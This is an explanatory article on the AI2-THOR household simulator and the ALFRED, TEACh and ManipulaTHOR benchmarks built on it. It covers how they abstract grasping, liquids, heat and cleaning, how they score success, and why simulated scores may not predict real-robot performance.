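# Simulator abstraction and the sim-to-real gap in household manipulation benchmarks

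## AI2-THOR and the household benchmarks built on it

The Allen Institute for AI released AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors, in 2017. An AI agent moves around a virtual world, usually a single room such as a kitchen or bedroom, and handles the objects in it. The simulator applies each action and returns images and data showing the result. Researchers have since built benchmarks on AI2-THOR, including ALFRED and TEACh, which concern household chores. In both, the agent receives a request such as "put a hot potato slice on the counter", and a scoring program checks whether a hot slice ends up there.

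Neither benchmark involves a physical robot, though both were designed with household robots in mind. How well a score indicates a robot's readiness to do a chore depends on how much of the chore the simulator computes and how much it skips.

### The simulated home

Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017) offered *AI2-THOR*, a virtual home, as a "scalable, fast and cheap proxy for real world experiments". They argued that robots are hard to put into many different houses, so researchers mostly test them in laboratories. Many learning algorithms also need thousands of attempts, which is more than robot motors can withstand, and a robot that has not yet learned its task may damage the furniture or itself. One copy of the simulator ran 70 actions per second, and eight copies on the same machine together ran 240.

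AI2-THOR's rooms run in Unity, a commercial video game engine. The original set has 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, which 3D artists modelled by hand from reference photographs. Most indoor simulators of the time let an agent do little more than move through a house. AI2-THOR added objects whose state the agent can change, so it can open a microwave, slice a loaf of bread or turn on a tap. Its developers later added other sets of scenes, including RoboTHOR, a set of 89 apartments. According to the Allen Institute for AI, 14 of these have physical counterparts. ALFRED and TEACh both use the original rooms.

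The agent in those rooms is a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) 0.2 metres in radius and 1.8 metres tall, and it cannot pass through solid objects. It has a camera but no arms, although the developers have since added other bodies, some with a working arm. It acts through discrete commands. MoveAhead moves it a fixed distance, typically 25 centimetres, RotateRight turns it by a fixed angle, and PickupObject puts an object in its possession.

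Each command fails if the room does not meet its preconditions. MoveAhead fails in front of a wall, and the command to open a microwave fails if the microwave is not nearby. PickupObject works when the target is in view, unobstructed and within range (1.5 metres by default), with no fingers or friction involved. This last rule is an abstraction, meaning a simple rule that gives the result of a physical process without computing the process.

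A Python script controls all this from outside the game engine, one command at a time. Unity carries out each command, takes a picture from the agent's camera, and returns it with the current state of the objects in the room in a bundle called an Event. The engine then waits for the next command, however long the agent takes to choose it.

According to the Allen Institute for AI's *environment state* documentation, an Event contains an image and a dictionary of metadata. The metadata record whether the last command succeeded and, if it failed, an error message giving the cause. For every object they also include a position, a list of the containers it sits in, a temperature that can only be hot, cold or room temperature, and values for states such as dirty or sliced. The documentation also specifies that an unsuccessful command leaves the room unchanged. A physical robot that fumbles a mug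 may knock it off the counter, whereas a failed pick-up in AI2-THOR uses up a step and, in the benchmarks, counts towards a limit on failed commands.

Agents don't normally see the metadata during testing. The revised text of *AI2-THOR* (2017) explains that access to it would make most tasks too easy, because a simple hand-written rule could solve them. Researchers use the metadata to generate demonstrations, compute rewards during training and score the results. The same stored values therefore define the simulated world and determine whether the agent has completed its task.

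### ALFRED: instructions written after the fact

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an agent can turn ordinary written English into a long sequence of actions. Shridhar and colleagues produced the solutions first and the instructions afterwards. They defined each task by one of seven types, an object, a destination and a room, for example "heat and place", a potato, a counter top and kitchen number 8. A planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, then solved the task using information that no tested agent has, namely the location of everything in the room and the exact effect of each command. Shridhar and colleagues produced three demonstrations, from different random starting positions, for each of 2,685 combinations, which gives 8,055 demonstrations averaging 50 steps.

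After the demonstrations were made, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, watched a video of each one and wrote how they would tell a "smart robot" to do the same thing. Each worker wrote one sentence for the overall goal and a set of step-by-step instructions. At least three people described each demonstration, and other workers compared the descriptions and threw out those that did not match the rest. The finished dataset has 25,743 sets of instructions.

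The agent gets this text and the view from its own camera. At every step it chooses one of 13 actions: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects, and Stop. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the current image. This is harder than naming the object from a list. Shridhar and colleagues took the idea from robotics, where some grasping systems also start from an outline of the target. They test agents both in rooms from training and in new ones, because an agent can do well in a familiar kitchen by remembering it.

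Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* that the dataset excluded any room arrangement for which the planner could find no solution. Every ALFRED task is therefore solvable under the simulator's rules, but kitchens with awkward layouts are left out.

### TEACh: two people and a chat window

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason et al., 2021) collects demonstrations from people, whereas ALFRED generated them with a planner. It pairs crowd workers as a Commander and a Follower. The Commander knows the task and can look up the remaining steps and the location of any object, but is present only as a floating camera and cannot touch anything. The Follower can move around and handle objects but does not know the task. The two type messages to each other, in any order and at any length. Some Commanders ask for a coffee and leave the rest to the Follower,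 while others dictate every move, down to which dirty mug to take out of the fridge and where to wash it.

The dataset keeps 3,047 successful sessions. Each record contains the room's initial state, every action and message, and the room's final state, so anyone can replay the session in AI2-THOR. The sessions cover 12 task types, from watering a plant, which took Followers about 52 actions on average, to preparing breakfast, which took about 295. Many types have variants (how many slices, which objects, which surface), 438 in all.

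Because a person solved each task, TEACh includes situations in which a rule-based planner would have failed. Deitke and colleagues give the example of a pot too big for the sink, which the Follower has to fill by carrying water to it in a cup.

Padmakumar and colleagues derived three tests for AI agents from the sessions:

- In Execution from Dialogue History, the agent receives the messages and actions from a session up to some point and has to carry out the Follower's next stretch of work.
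- In Trajectory from Dialogue, it receives all the messages of a session at once and has to produce everything the Follower did, from the beginning.
- In Two-Agent Task Completion, software plays both roles, so that one agent must look up the task and explain it in words to another, which does the work.

### How the benchmarks compute success

An episode ends when the agent issues Stop or reaches a limit on steps or failed commands. The scoring program then checks the final state of the room. For ALFRED, it checks a list of goal conditions for the task. For TEACh, it checks whether the room shows the same changes that the human Follower made.

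Write $F$ for the set of expected changes and $\hat{E}$ for the set of changes present at the end of the agent's attempt. The episode counts as a success if everything in $F$ is also in $\hat{E}$, and as a failure otherwise. The success rate is the share of test episodes that end in success, that is, with every goal condition met. Goal-condition success gives partial credit:

$$GC = \frac{|F \cap \hat{E}|}{|F|}$$

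The benchmarks compute this fraction for each episode and then average over episodes, so a task with two conditions counts as much as a task with five.

Shridhar and colleagues illustrate both measures with the task of putting a hot potato slice on the counter, which has four goal conditions: a potato has been sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter top, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter top. An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets two of the four, so its goal-condition score is 50 per cent and its success score is zero. The fourth condition is needed for cases where an agent heats one slice, leaves it in the microwave and puts another on the counter, which meets the other three conditions and scores 75 per cent but doesn't complete the task.

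Both benchmarks also report versions of these scores that penalise dawdling. They multiply the score by

$$\frac{L^*}{\max(L^*, \hat{L})}$$

where $L^*$ is the number of actions in the reference demonstration and $\hat{L}$ the number the agent took. An agent that succeeds in 100 actions where the demonstration needed 50 gets half credit, and one that finds a shorter route gets no bonus.

The scoring program compares a small set of stored values. For example, TEACh defines a plate of toast as an object of the type "sliced bread" with its "cooked" value set to 1, a plate with its "dirty" value set to 0, and the plate's name in the list of things that contain the bread. The definition also requires a knife somewhere in the room. Unweighted success does not depend on how the bread reached that condition, and changes outside the expected set do not lower it, so an agent that leaves the fridge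 open and the tap running scores the same as one that tidies up.

### Four words that are easy to confuse

Planning is choosing which actions to take on which objects, and in what order: find a knife, slice the potato, heat a slice, take it to the counter. Execution is carrying out each action. A robot has to drive up to the counter without hitting a chair, reach past the kettle, and grip a damp slice of potato without dropping it. AI2-THOR's abstracted commands deliberately spare the agent most of the execution. Deitke and colleagues describe ALFRED as a benchmark that omits low-level manipulation to concentrate on high-level planning, and *AI2-THOR* recommends abstracted commands for the same purpose.

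The separation is imperfect because an ALFRED agent still has to navigate the room step by step and recognise objects such as potatoes. A low score can therefore come from poor visual perception as easily as from poor planning, but not from poor grasping.

People often confuse transfer with predictive validity. Transfer means using a policy trained in simulation on a real robot. A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Kolve and colleagues hoped that near-photographic scenes would help with transfer, and reported that a navigation model trained in AI2-THOR worked on real robots after some additional training. Predictive validity is how well simulated scores predict real ones, either their values or their ranking. Deitke and colleagues call much the same thing "sim2real predictivity".

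The sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and on a physical robot, can be large even when simulation ranks policies correctly. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 40 per cent of simulated trials, and in 40, 30 and 20 per cent of matching trials on a robot. Every policy loses half its success, and the gap reaches 40 points, but choosing by simulated score would still pick the best one. Now suppose that one policy scores 75 per cent in simulation and 30 on the robot, while another scores 70 on both. The second policy transfers perfectly, but choosing by simulated score would pick the first.

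In ALFRED and TEACh, the agent only outputs commands such as "pick up the object at these pixels", and a robot needs additional software to carry them out. The agent's performance in a real kitchen would therefore depend partly on that software, which the benchmarks don't test.

The omissions raise the questions of which sound plans fail and which weak plans pass because of them, and whether the resulting scores predict how well a real robot would do.

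## How a simulated agent moves, grasps and puts things down

To move a mug from a kitchen counter to the sink, a TEACh agent handles it with two commands, Pickup and Place, and supplies a point on its current camera image with each one. The software does the rest, whereas a physical robot would have to work out exactly where the mug is, reach it, close its hand around it and let go without breaking it.

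### Picking up the mug

To act on an object, the agent gives a point in the image as two numbers between 0 and 1. For the test in which software plays both Commander and Follower, Padmakumar and colleagues wrote a scripted Commander whose messages are lists of commands that the Follower carries out one by one. Their sample message ends "Pickup Mug at 0.57 0.25", meaning a point 57 per cent of the way across the image and a quarter of the way down. Their trained agent instead predicts an action and a type of object. An image-recognition network then outlines an object of that type in the image, and the centre of the outline becomes the point.

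A layer of software between the agent and AI2-THOR then matches the point to an object. It reads the true segmentation mask, which maps each pixel of the image to an object. The mask contains no recognition errors because the engine that drew the image also produced the mask. The software looks in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels around the point and selects an object on which the requested action is possible. Images from the TEACh sessions are 900 pixels wide, so the patch covers about 1 per cent of the width. If an agent tries to pick up a mug but the point lands on the counter just beside it, the software can still select the mug, because an agent can't pick up a counter.

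From here on, the simulator uses the mug's exact position and shape. A robot's vision software has to estimate both from camera images, and an error of two centimetres can make the fingers miss the mug. In TEACh, an agent whose aim is roughly right picks up the mug, and the small error has no further effect.

AI2-THOR then checks that the mug is in view, unobstructed and within 1.5 metres. The Allen Institute for AI counts the mug as in view if part of it is in the frame, and as unobstructed if a straight ray from the camera reaches it without hitting another object first. The distance is measured from the vertical line through the agent's centre.

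The distance is measured from a vertical line, so height doesn't count. A mug on a top shelf is as easy to reach as one on the counter, as long as the camera can see it. The ray also needs to reach only one point on the mug. An agent can take a mug from behind a row of bottles if part of the handle shows between them, whereas an arm would have to go around the bottles or move them.

The ray that tests visibility passes through glass, so a sponge behind a glass shower door counts as visible. *AI2-THOR* explains that the sponge is still not "interactable", and an agent that tries to take it gets an error.

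PickupObject also checks that nothing obstructs the agent's hand, which is a fixed position in front of the camera, and that the mug does not overlap a wall or cupboard once it is there. The mug then teleports into the hand, to use the Allen Institute for AI's word. The agent never decides whether to take the mug by the handle or the rim, how far to open a gripper or how hard to squeeze.

AI2-THOR stores a mass for a mug and uses it when an agent pushes or throws the mug. The agent sets a force in newtons, and the same force moves a heavy object less far than a light one. PickupObject has no force setting, so a pot is as easy to lift as a spoon.

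Carrying an object still has some consequences. An egg on a plate moves with the plate, and a large object blocks part of the agent's view. But as the agent carries the mug to the sink, the mug returns to its default position and angle after every step and turn, even if the agent has just used a command to shift or rotate it. Because of this reset, small slips can't build up until the agent drops the mug.

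### Putting it down, with and without physics

At the sink, the agent issues Place with a point on the sink. The corresponding AI2-THOR command, PutObject, takes the name of a receptacle, an object that can hold others, such as a sink, table or sofa. The command fails if the agent is out of range, if the simulator's rules don't allow that kind of object in that receptacle, or if the object doesn't fit. Researchers can switch off only the first two restrictions. In the TEACh sessions, the human Followers saw simulator messages explaining such failures, for example that a receptacle was too full.

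The placeStationary setting determines how the mug is positioned. If it is True, AI2-THOR puts the mug at a valid spot in the sink without using physics, and the mug stays there. If it is False, the physics engine determines the final position, and an object on an uneven surface may roll around or fall off. The Allen Institute for AI warns that placement with physics is not deterministic, so the same command in the same room can give different results from run to run.

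With the setting at True, every run of the same commands ends the same way, which researchers need if they want to replay a demonstration or compare two agents fairly. (Padmakumar and colleagues lost some of their sessions to replay problems.) But an apple placed on a rounded surface then stays there, so the agent gets no sign that the placement was poor. With False, the apple may roll onto the floor, as it might in a real kitchen. But the variation between runs comes from the engine's calculations, so it doesn't show how often a real apple would roll off.

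AI2-THOR also has a simpler release action, DropHandObject, which lets the object fall from wherever it is held, with no guarantee that it lands in the intended receptacle. An agent can combine this with the commands that shift a held object, for example to hold a sponge out over a distant surface and drop it. TEACh's Followers don't have this option. Their actions for handling objects are Pickup, Place, Open, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Slice and Pour. Slice and Pour cause state changes, which the simulator abstracts differently.

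The simulator normally returns a picture only after each command, so an agent moving a mug to the sink can't see that the mug is about to hit the tap and correct the movement. Researchers who want to see the intermediate stages can pause the physics and advance it in small steps. The Allen Institute for AI notes that if they switch the automatic mode back on too early, anything still moving freezes where it is.

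### The ladder of abstraction

Simulators can model the handling of objects in several ways. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a common task for the field, in which an agent has to bring a room or a table top into a specified state. It left the choice of the agent's body open and described three main examples on a spectrum from abstract to realistic.

The simplest model of grasping is the magic pointer, which works like the controls of a video game. The agent moves around, controls where it looks and, in some versions, moves a pointer on the screen. When it issues the pick command, the simulator casts a ray a short distance forward, and the agent holds the first object the ray hits. AI2-THOR works this way, with the ray passing through the chosen point of the image. In Habitat, another simulator of home interiors, Batra and colleagues used a fixed crosshair with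 a range of one metre, and the object went into an invisible backpack until the agent released it. The magic pointer leaves out almost everything about the hand. There is no arm that could be too short or bump into a shelf, no grip that could be in the wrong place and no force that could be too weak. A held object can still collide with other things, so the agent can do some crude physical work with it.

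At the middle level of abstraction, the agent controls a simulated arm, either by setting its joint angles or by specifying where its end should go. The agent must now account for the arm's length and shape, because a mug at the back of a deep cupboard may be out of reach, or the elbow may be in the way. Any object close enough to the end of the arm still attaches to it on command, so the agent doesn't have to choose a grasp pose (the gripper's position and angle relative to the object), and the object can't slip.

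The top rung is full physics. The agent's actions are commands to the joints of a simulated robot, and the gripper has to hold the object through contact forces that the simulator computes. The simplest model of such contact, Coulomb friction, shows what the lower rungs skip. Suppose two flat fingers press on the sides of a mug of mass $m$, each with force $N$, and the friction coefficient between finger and mug is $\mu$. The mug stays in the grip only if

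$$2\mu N \geq mg$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a mug of 0.3 kilograms and a coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons. If the mug is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger needs more than 7 newtons, and a robot that still presses with 3 drops it. On the two lower rungs there is no $N$ for the agent to get wrong.

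| | Magic pointer | Arm with abstracted grasp | Full physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | Its position, its view and a point on the image | Its position and the arm | Its joints and gripper |
| Reach | A distance limit | The arm's length and joints | The arm's length and joints |
| Arm collisions | None, as there is no arm | Computed in ManipulaTHOR | Computed |
| Grasp pose | Skipped | Skipped | The agent must find one that works |
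| Force, friction and slip | Skipped | Skipped | Computed |

Batra and colleagues recommend full physics where possible. They also point out that a method that uses the magic pointer is not directly comparable to one that works in full physics, because full physics makes the task harder. This applies directly to ALFRED and TEACh. A fair comparison needs agents tested at similar levels of abstraction and in similarly difficult rooms, so success rates of 60 per cent at one level and 30 per cent at another don't show which agent is better.

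They also thought that an agent should score zero if it reaches the goal but wrecks the rest of the room. They proposed a "do no harm" test, such as checking that no object outside the task has moved. The success rates of ALFRED and TEACh include no such check. The effect of omitting it can be seen on the middle rung, where researchers have counted success with and without such a check.

### ManipulaTHOR: an arm without fingers

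*ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021) gave AI2-THOR's agents an arm modelled on Kinova's robot arms, with limbs of equal length and joints that swivel. The arm can reach any point in a hemisphere with a radius of 0.6335 metres, and the agent can raise or lower the whole arm along its body. An ordinary AI2-THOR agent can take things within 1.5 metres, although the two distances are measured from different points on the body. The agent normally specifies where the wrist should go, and the software calculates the joint angles that put it there. The physics engine simulates any collisions along the way, so a careless movement can push a vase along a shelf and into the next object.

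The simulated arm ends in a sphere instead of fingers. When the agent issues the pick-up command, any object the simulator classes as portable attaches to the hand if it is inside or touching the sphere. The Allen Institute for AI's *ManipulaTHOR API Reference* describes this as a "magnet sphere". Researchers can set its radius to anything between 4 and 50 centimetres and can restrict a pick-up to particular objects. With a small sphere, the agent has to bring the hand right up to a mug, while with the largest it can pick up the mug from half a metre away.

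Other settings make the arm more or less physically realistic. In one mode the arm can reach through the agent's own body. A long time step makes it jump between positions with few collision checks along the way, and a mass limit stops it from moving heavy objects that it touches directly. Researchers can also have the arm return to its starting pose whenever it hits something.

Ehsani and colleagues tested the arm with a task that they named ArmPointNav. The agent has to go to an object in a kitchen, pick it up, carry it to another place and put it down there. It knows both places as coordinates relative to its arm, so it doesn't have to understand language or search the room. At each step it chooses one of 13 actions:

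- move forward by 20 centimetres, or turn left or right by 45 degrees
- move the wrist by 5 centimetres in one of six directions
- raise or lower the arm by 7 centimetres
- attempt a pick-up, or declare the task done

Some objects are hard to reach. In one example, a bowl blocks a tomato, so the agent has to move the bowl first. In another, a lettuce lies on a shelf next to a vase, and the arm has to reach it without hitting the shelf or the vase. With the magic pointer, the agent could take the lettuce in one step.

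The agent learned by trial and error over 20 million frames in 20 kitchens with six types of object. Ehsani and colleagues then tested it on both the familiar types and six new ones in five new kitchens, and on the new types in the training kitchens. The ordinary success rate counts deliveries regardless of collisions, while the stricter one counts only those in which neither the agent nor its arm hit or moved anything else. The table shows both rates and the share of episodes in which the agent picked up the object.

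| Test | Picked up (%) | Delivered (%) | Delivered without disturbance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kitchens, familiar object types | 89.9 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| New kitchens, new object types | 84.3 | 62.1 | 32.7 |
| Familiar kitchens, new object types | 90.6 | 74.6 | 32.2 |

In the first test, the agent disturbed something in about 43 per cent of its successful deliveries. The second and third tests differ only in whether the agent knew the kitchens. It succeeded in 74.6 per cent of deliveries in familiar kitchens and 62.1 per cent in unfamiliar ones. If deliveries that disturbed something are excluded, the two rates are practically equal, so nearly all of the advantage in familiar kitchens came from deliveries in which the agent knocked into something. ALFRED and TEACh use a magic pointer instead of an arm, so these collisions can't happen there.

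Carrying was harder than picking up. With familiar object types, the agent picked up the object in nine out of ten episodes but failed to deliver it in nearly a quarter of those. This is partly because the sphere makes picking up easy, since the agent only has to bring the hand to coordinates it already knows. A gripper with fingers would presumably fail to pick up the object more often, which would lower both delivery rates.

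Ehsani and colleagues also trained two separate networks, one for reaching the object and one for carrying it. The networks picked up the object in 91.6 per cent of episodes but never delivered it. The second network could learn only from episodes in which the first had succeeded, and could not use anything the first had learned about moving the arm.

Later work on the same task focused on collisions. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) makes success without disturbance the objective, meaning that the agent completes the task and the other objects have moved less than about one centimetre by the end of the episode. Its training method greatly improved results on this measure without lowering the ordinary success rate. The collisions in the original results were therefore partly due to the reward that Ehsani and colleagues used, which had no penalty for them.

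### Idealised movement and sensing

The standard AI2-THOR agent moves exactly as far as commanded, which a wheeled robot never does. By default, it moves in 25-centimetre steps between points on a grid and turns exactly 90 degrees at a time. A wall stops it without changing its heading. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Agent Navigation* page for an older version of the simulator, its camera tilts in 30-degree steps, from 30 degrees above the horizontal to 60 below.

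Exact movement lets an agent keep track of its position by counting. If it has gone eight steps forward, turned right and gone four more, it knows where it is without looking. A robot that does the same accumulates errors. Suppose the length of each step varies independently around 25 centimetres with a standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ steps in a straight line, the standard deviation of the total distance is

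$$\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

With $\sigma$ at 1 centimetre, a robot that has driven four metres in 16 steps is typically off by about 4 centimetres. Errors in direction are worse. A robot that starts out pointing one degree to the side is 7 centimetres off course after the same four metres, which is enough to miss a mug.

The developers simulate such errors in RoboTHOR, the set of apartments for comparing simulated with physical robots. According to the Allen Institute for AI, its simulator draws the length of each step and the angle of each turn from a normal distribution around the intended value. Researchers choose the standard deviation, so the simulated errors resemble a real robot's only if they choose it well.

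AI2-THOR can also provide perfect perception. With each image, it can return each pixel's distance from the agent in metres and an exact mask of each object. The metadata contain the positions of the objects and the agent. A script can retrieve every spot on the floor where the agent could stand, or every pose from which it would see a given apple, and then teleport the agent to one of them. Agents under test don't normally get this information.

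Batra and colleagues describe a ladder for sensing much like the one for grasping. At the bottom, the agent receives the true positions of objects. On the next level it receives masks and depth images, as if from a good vision system, and at the top it has only simulated cameras and other sensors, with realistic noise. They advise adding errors on the lower levels too, such as mislabelled pixels, so that an agent can't rely on perfect information. TEACh is difficult to place on this ladder because its agent chooses a point using only a camera image, which is near the top, but the software then uses the true mask to identify the object at that point.

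Ehsani and colleagues trained the ArmPointNav agent with different sensors to measure how much such information helps. All versions received the exact coordinates of the object and its destination. In new kitchens with familiar types of object, they scored as follows.

| What the agent received besides coordinates | Picked up (%) | Delivered (%) | Delivered without disturbance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
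| Nothing | 66.8 | 18.7 | 10.3 |
| Colour images | 68.3 | 37.7 | 21.2 |
| Colour and depth images | 86.8 | 62.8 | 37.1 |
| Depth images | 89.9 | 68.7 | 39.4 |

An agent without any camera picked up the object in two thirds of its episodes, because it knew where the object was and, with the sphere, did not have to work out how to grip it. Colour images barely increased pick-ups but doubled deliveries, probably because an agent has to see obstacles to carry something past them. Depth images helped most. The low score for colour images may partly reflect the simple network used, as Ehsani and colleagues caution that a more complex network or a different training method might make better use of colour.

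The coordinates the agent receives at every step are the less realistic part of the set-up, because nobody tells a household robot that the mug is 1.32 metres ahead and 14 centimetres to the left. *Object Manipulation via Visual Target Localization* (2022) removes the coordinates. The agent gets a picture of the kind of object it should find and must estimate the object's position relative to itself from its camera images. It must keep that estimate up to date when it can't see the object, which happens often because the object may be outside the frame, the agent's own arm may cover it, or the recognition software may miss it.

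### Why the designers left so much out

One reason is speed. Ehsani and colleagues trained the agent with the arm at about 300 frames per second on a machine with eight graphics processors. A navigation agent in AI2-THOR, with no arm and only rudimentary collision checks, reached about 800 on the same machine. The arm agent needed 20 million frames, which take about 18 and a half hours at 300 frames per second and 7 hours at 800. The extra time goes to detecting collisions accurately and calculating where the objects go. This is not an exact comparison between an arm and a magic pointer, since the faster agent did not pick up anything, but casting a ray takes little computation by comparison.

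*AI2-THOR* reports a similar comparison with Habitat, whose first version had no arm and no objects that change state. On the same navigation task, training averaged 168 frames per second in AI2-THOR and 231 in Habitat. The two simulators use different engines, so the interactive objects can account for only part of the gap.

An abstracted grasp also shortens the task. In ArmPointNav, successful attempts to move one object took 78 steps on average, including 20-centimetre steps across the kitchen. ALFRED's planner, which knew the whole room in advance, completed an entire chore in 50 steps on average. People already take about 295 actions to prepare breakfast in TEACh. If each pick-up and placement took dozens of small arm movements, the episode would run to thousands of steps, and an agent learning from its final result would have great difficulty telling which steps were mistakes.

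Another reason to simplify grasping is that it lets researchers study other problems separately. Robotics researchers have worked on grasping for decades, and it is hard enough to be a project in itself. Ehsani and colleagues chose the sphere so that others could study how to move objects through a cluttered kitchen without first solving grasping, and they hoped to add real grasping to ManipulaTHOR later. Batra and colleagues see a use for the magic pointer in research on perception, where the details of manipulation would be a distraction. Realistic grasping adds little to a study of whether an agent understands "put the clean mug in the coffee machine" if most of the failures come from the mug slipping out of the gripper.

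The argument holds as long as the omitted part is a separate problem that someone else can solve and plug in. It is weaker where the plan depends on the hand, as when a robot must move bottles to reach a mug or put down a plate to open the fridge. Batra and colleagues were aware of this, and advised that objects in a simulation should move because forces act on them. But of the five test tasks they released with their proposal, only the three with fixed robot arms follow that advice. The other two, in which the agent moves around a room or a house as it must in a household chore, use the magic pointer.

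## How liquids, heat, dirt and cutting are represented

When a TEACh agent puts a dirty mug in the sink and turns on the tap, the mug becomes clean. AI2-THOR keeps a set of values for every object in the room, and it switches the mug's isDirty value from True to False. The mug then looks clean in the next image. AI2-THOR does not compute how the water runs over the mug or loosens the grime.

AI2-THOR represents liquids, heat and cutting as true-or-false object properties. A mug has isFilledWithLiquid, a potato has isCooked and isSliced, and a lamp has isToggled, which is True when the lamp is on. Doors and drawers have a continuous property, openness, which ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).

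### Commands and automatic rules

A script can change most of these values directly. According to AI2-THOR's documentation, CookObject cooks a potato without a stove and CleanObject cleans a mug without water. Normally the object has to be in view and within range, but the forceAction setting removes both conditions.

TEACh's Followers have no command for cooking or cleaning. They have to bring the right objects together, and an automatic rule then changes the objects' properties. If a Follower turns on a microwave with a potato inside, the rule sets the potato's isCooked to True and its temperature to Hot.

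The rules depend on the object type. In the rule table for version 2.1.0 of AI2-THOR, a coffee machine accepts only mugs, a toaster accepts only bread slices, and a burner accepts only pots, pans and kettles. Apples have a temperature but no cooked state, so an apple in a running microwave gets hot but does not cook. According to the table in AI2-THOR's *actionable properties*, mugs, plates and pans can be dirty, but forks, knives and spoons cannot. A benchmark that relies on these values can therefore include washing plates but not cutlery.

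Doors close again and clean mugs can get dirty, but cooking, slicing and breaking are permanent until a script resets the room.

*iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which presents a rival simulator from Stanford, compares AI2-THOR's actions with those in the formal languages that planning programs use. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. A planner of this kind generated ALFRED's demonstrations. Under these rules, a plan works if the preconditions hold at every step, and nothing that happens during a step can make the plan fail.

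### Filling and pouring

A container in AI2-THOR is either empty or filled, and the liquid can be water, coffee or wine. An empty mug under a running tap fills with water automatically. The simulator doesn't store the amount, so the mug can't be half full or overflow.

The liquid stays in the mug until the mug tips more than 90 degrees from upright. It then "disappears", as AI2-THOR's documentation puts it, and leaves no puddle on the floor. A real mug spills much sooner, because the surface of the liquid stays level while the mug tilts. If the mug has an inner radius $r$ and the liquid stands a distance $d$ below the rim, spilling begins at the angle $\theta$ for which

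$$\tan\theta = \frac{d}{r}$$

A real mug with a radius of 4 centimetres and coffee 1 centimetre below the rim would start to spill at a tilt of about 14 degrees. The simulated mug could tilt to 89 degrees without spilling.

TEACh's Boil Potato task also represents whether a pot is filled as only True or False. When a Follower fills the pot from a cup, one cupful counts as much as filling it to the brim, though in a real kitchen one cupful might not cover the potato.

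Some other simulators represent the liquid itself, so an agent that pours badly can miss the cup. In iGibson 2.0, a tap releases droplets that a cup can hold and a towel can absorb, and the towel's wetness is the number of droplets it has absorbed. The simulator behind *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, tracks the position of every fluid particle.

### Heating and cooking

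Every object in AI2-THOR is Hot, Cold or at room temperature. A lit burner makes the things on it Hot, and a fridge makes its contents Cold. According to AI2-THOR's documentation of object types, objects return to room temperature over time once they leave the source of heat or cold.

Whether food is cooked is stored separately from its temperature, so a cooked potato that has cooled down is still cooked. The rules have no cooking times, heat settings, or values for burnt or half-raw food, so the agent never has to decide when to take the pan off the stove. A newspaper over a lit burner becomes Hot but doesn't change in any other way.

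Li and colleagues wanted the agent to have to control the temperature. iGibson 2.0 stores it in degrees, starting from a room temperature of 23, and updates it at every time step:

$$T_o^{t+1} = T_o^t \left(1 + \Delta_{sim}\, r\, (T - T_o^t)\right)$$

Here $T_o^t$ is the object's temperature at step $t$, $T$ is the temperature of the heat source, $r$ sets how fast the source heats things, and $\Delta_{sim}$ is the simulated time that passes in one step. The rise in each step depends on both the object's temperature and how far it is below the source's, so the object warms fastest at half the source's temperature and more slowly after that. It counts as cooked once it has reached a certain temperature and as burnt at a higher one, and a burnt fish keeps its burnt look after it cools. As a simplification, each object has a single temperature, so a potato can't be hot outside and cold in the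 middle.

### Cutting, washing and opening

AI2-THOR's SliceObject command takes the name of the object to cut, but has no settings for the knife, angle or force. To slice a potato, the simulator deletes it and puts slices in exactly the same place, with masses that add up to the original's. In iGibson 2.0, the sharp edge of a knife has to press on the food with more than a set force. The food then always splits into two halves, which can't be cut any smaller, so this simulator also leaves out most of what slicing involves.

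AI2-THOR stores a single clean-or-dirty value for each object, so a mug can't be clean outside and stained inside. Washing needs only running water from a tap or shower head, with no soap or scrubbing. The same value marks an unmade bed as dirty until somebody makes it. In iGibson 2.0, dirt consists of particles on the surface, and the agent has to touch each one with the right part of a cleaning tool. A dry cloth removes dust, but stains need a wet tool such as a soaked scrubber. An agent that misses a patch leaves the object partly dirty.

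Doors and drawers are simulated less crudely. The agent can open them partway, and if one hits something as it opens, the command fails and the door or drawer returns to its previous position. But the agent doesn't need to find a handle or pull against a stiff hinge. Agents with an arm can open objects gradually, but neither ALFRED nor TEACh uses the arm.

### Making coffee

Make Coffee, one of the simplest TEACh tasks, succeeds if there is a clean mug filled with coffee somewhere in the room. In one session that Padmakumar and colleagues describe, the only instruction at the start is a request for coffee. In another, the mug is dirty and in the fridge, and the Follower has to make space in a crowded sink before washing the mug.

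In the second case, the rules determine the order of the commands. Running water cleans an empty, dirty mug but also fills it with water. A coffee machine fills a mug only if the mug is empty, so the Follower has to pour out the water before using the machine.

The table gives the commands for this case once the sink is clear, leaving out the walking and turning in between.

| Follower's command | What a robot with one arm would have to do | What could go wrong |
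|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | Grip the handle, pull until the seal gives, and back away as the door swings | The gripper slips off, or the door hits the robot |
| Pickup the mug | Reach past the other food and close the gripper on the mug | A bottle falls over, or the mug slips or cracks |
| Close the fridge | Push the door with its body, or put the mug down first | The door stays ajar, or the mug bangs against it |
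| Place the mug in the sink | Lower the mug until it stands upright under the tap | The mug chips or tips over |
| ToggleOn the faucet | Move the lever the right way, then scrub the mug with a brush while nothing holds the mug still | Water splashes onto the floor, or coffee stains remain |
| ToggleOff the faucet | Put the brush down and push the lever back | The tap keeps dripping, or the arm knocks the mug |
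| Pickup the mug | Grip a wet mug full of water | The mug slips, or water spills on the robot |
| Pour the water into the sink | Turn the wrist far enough, with the mug over the basin | Water lands on the counter, or some stays in the mug |
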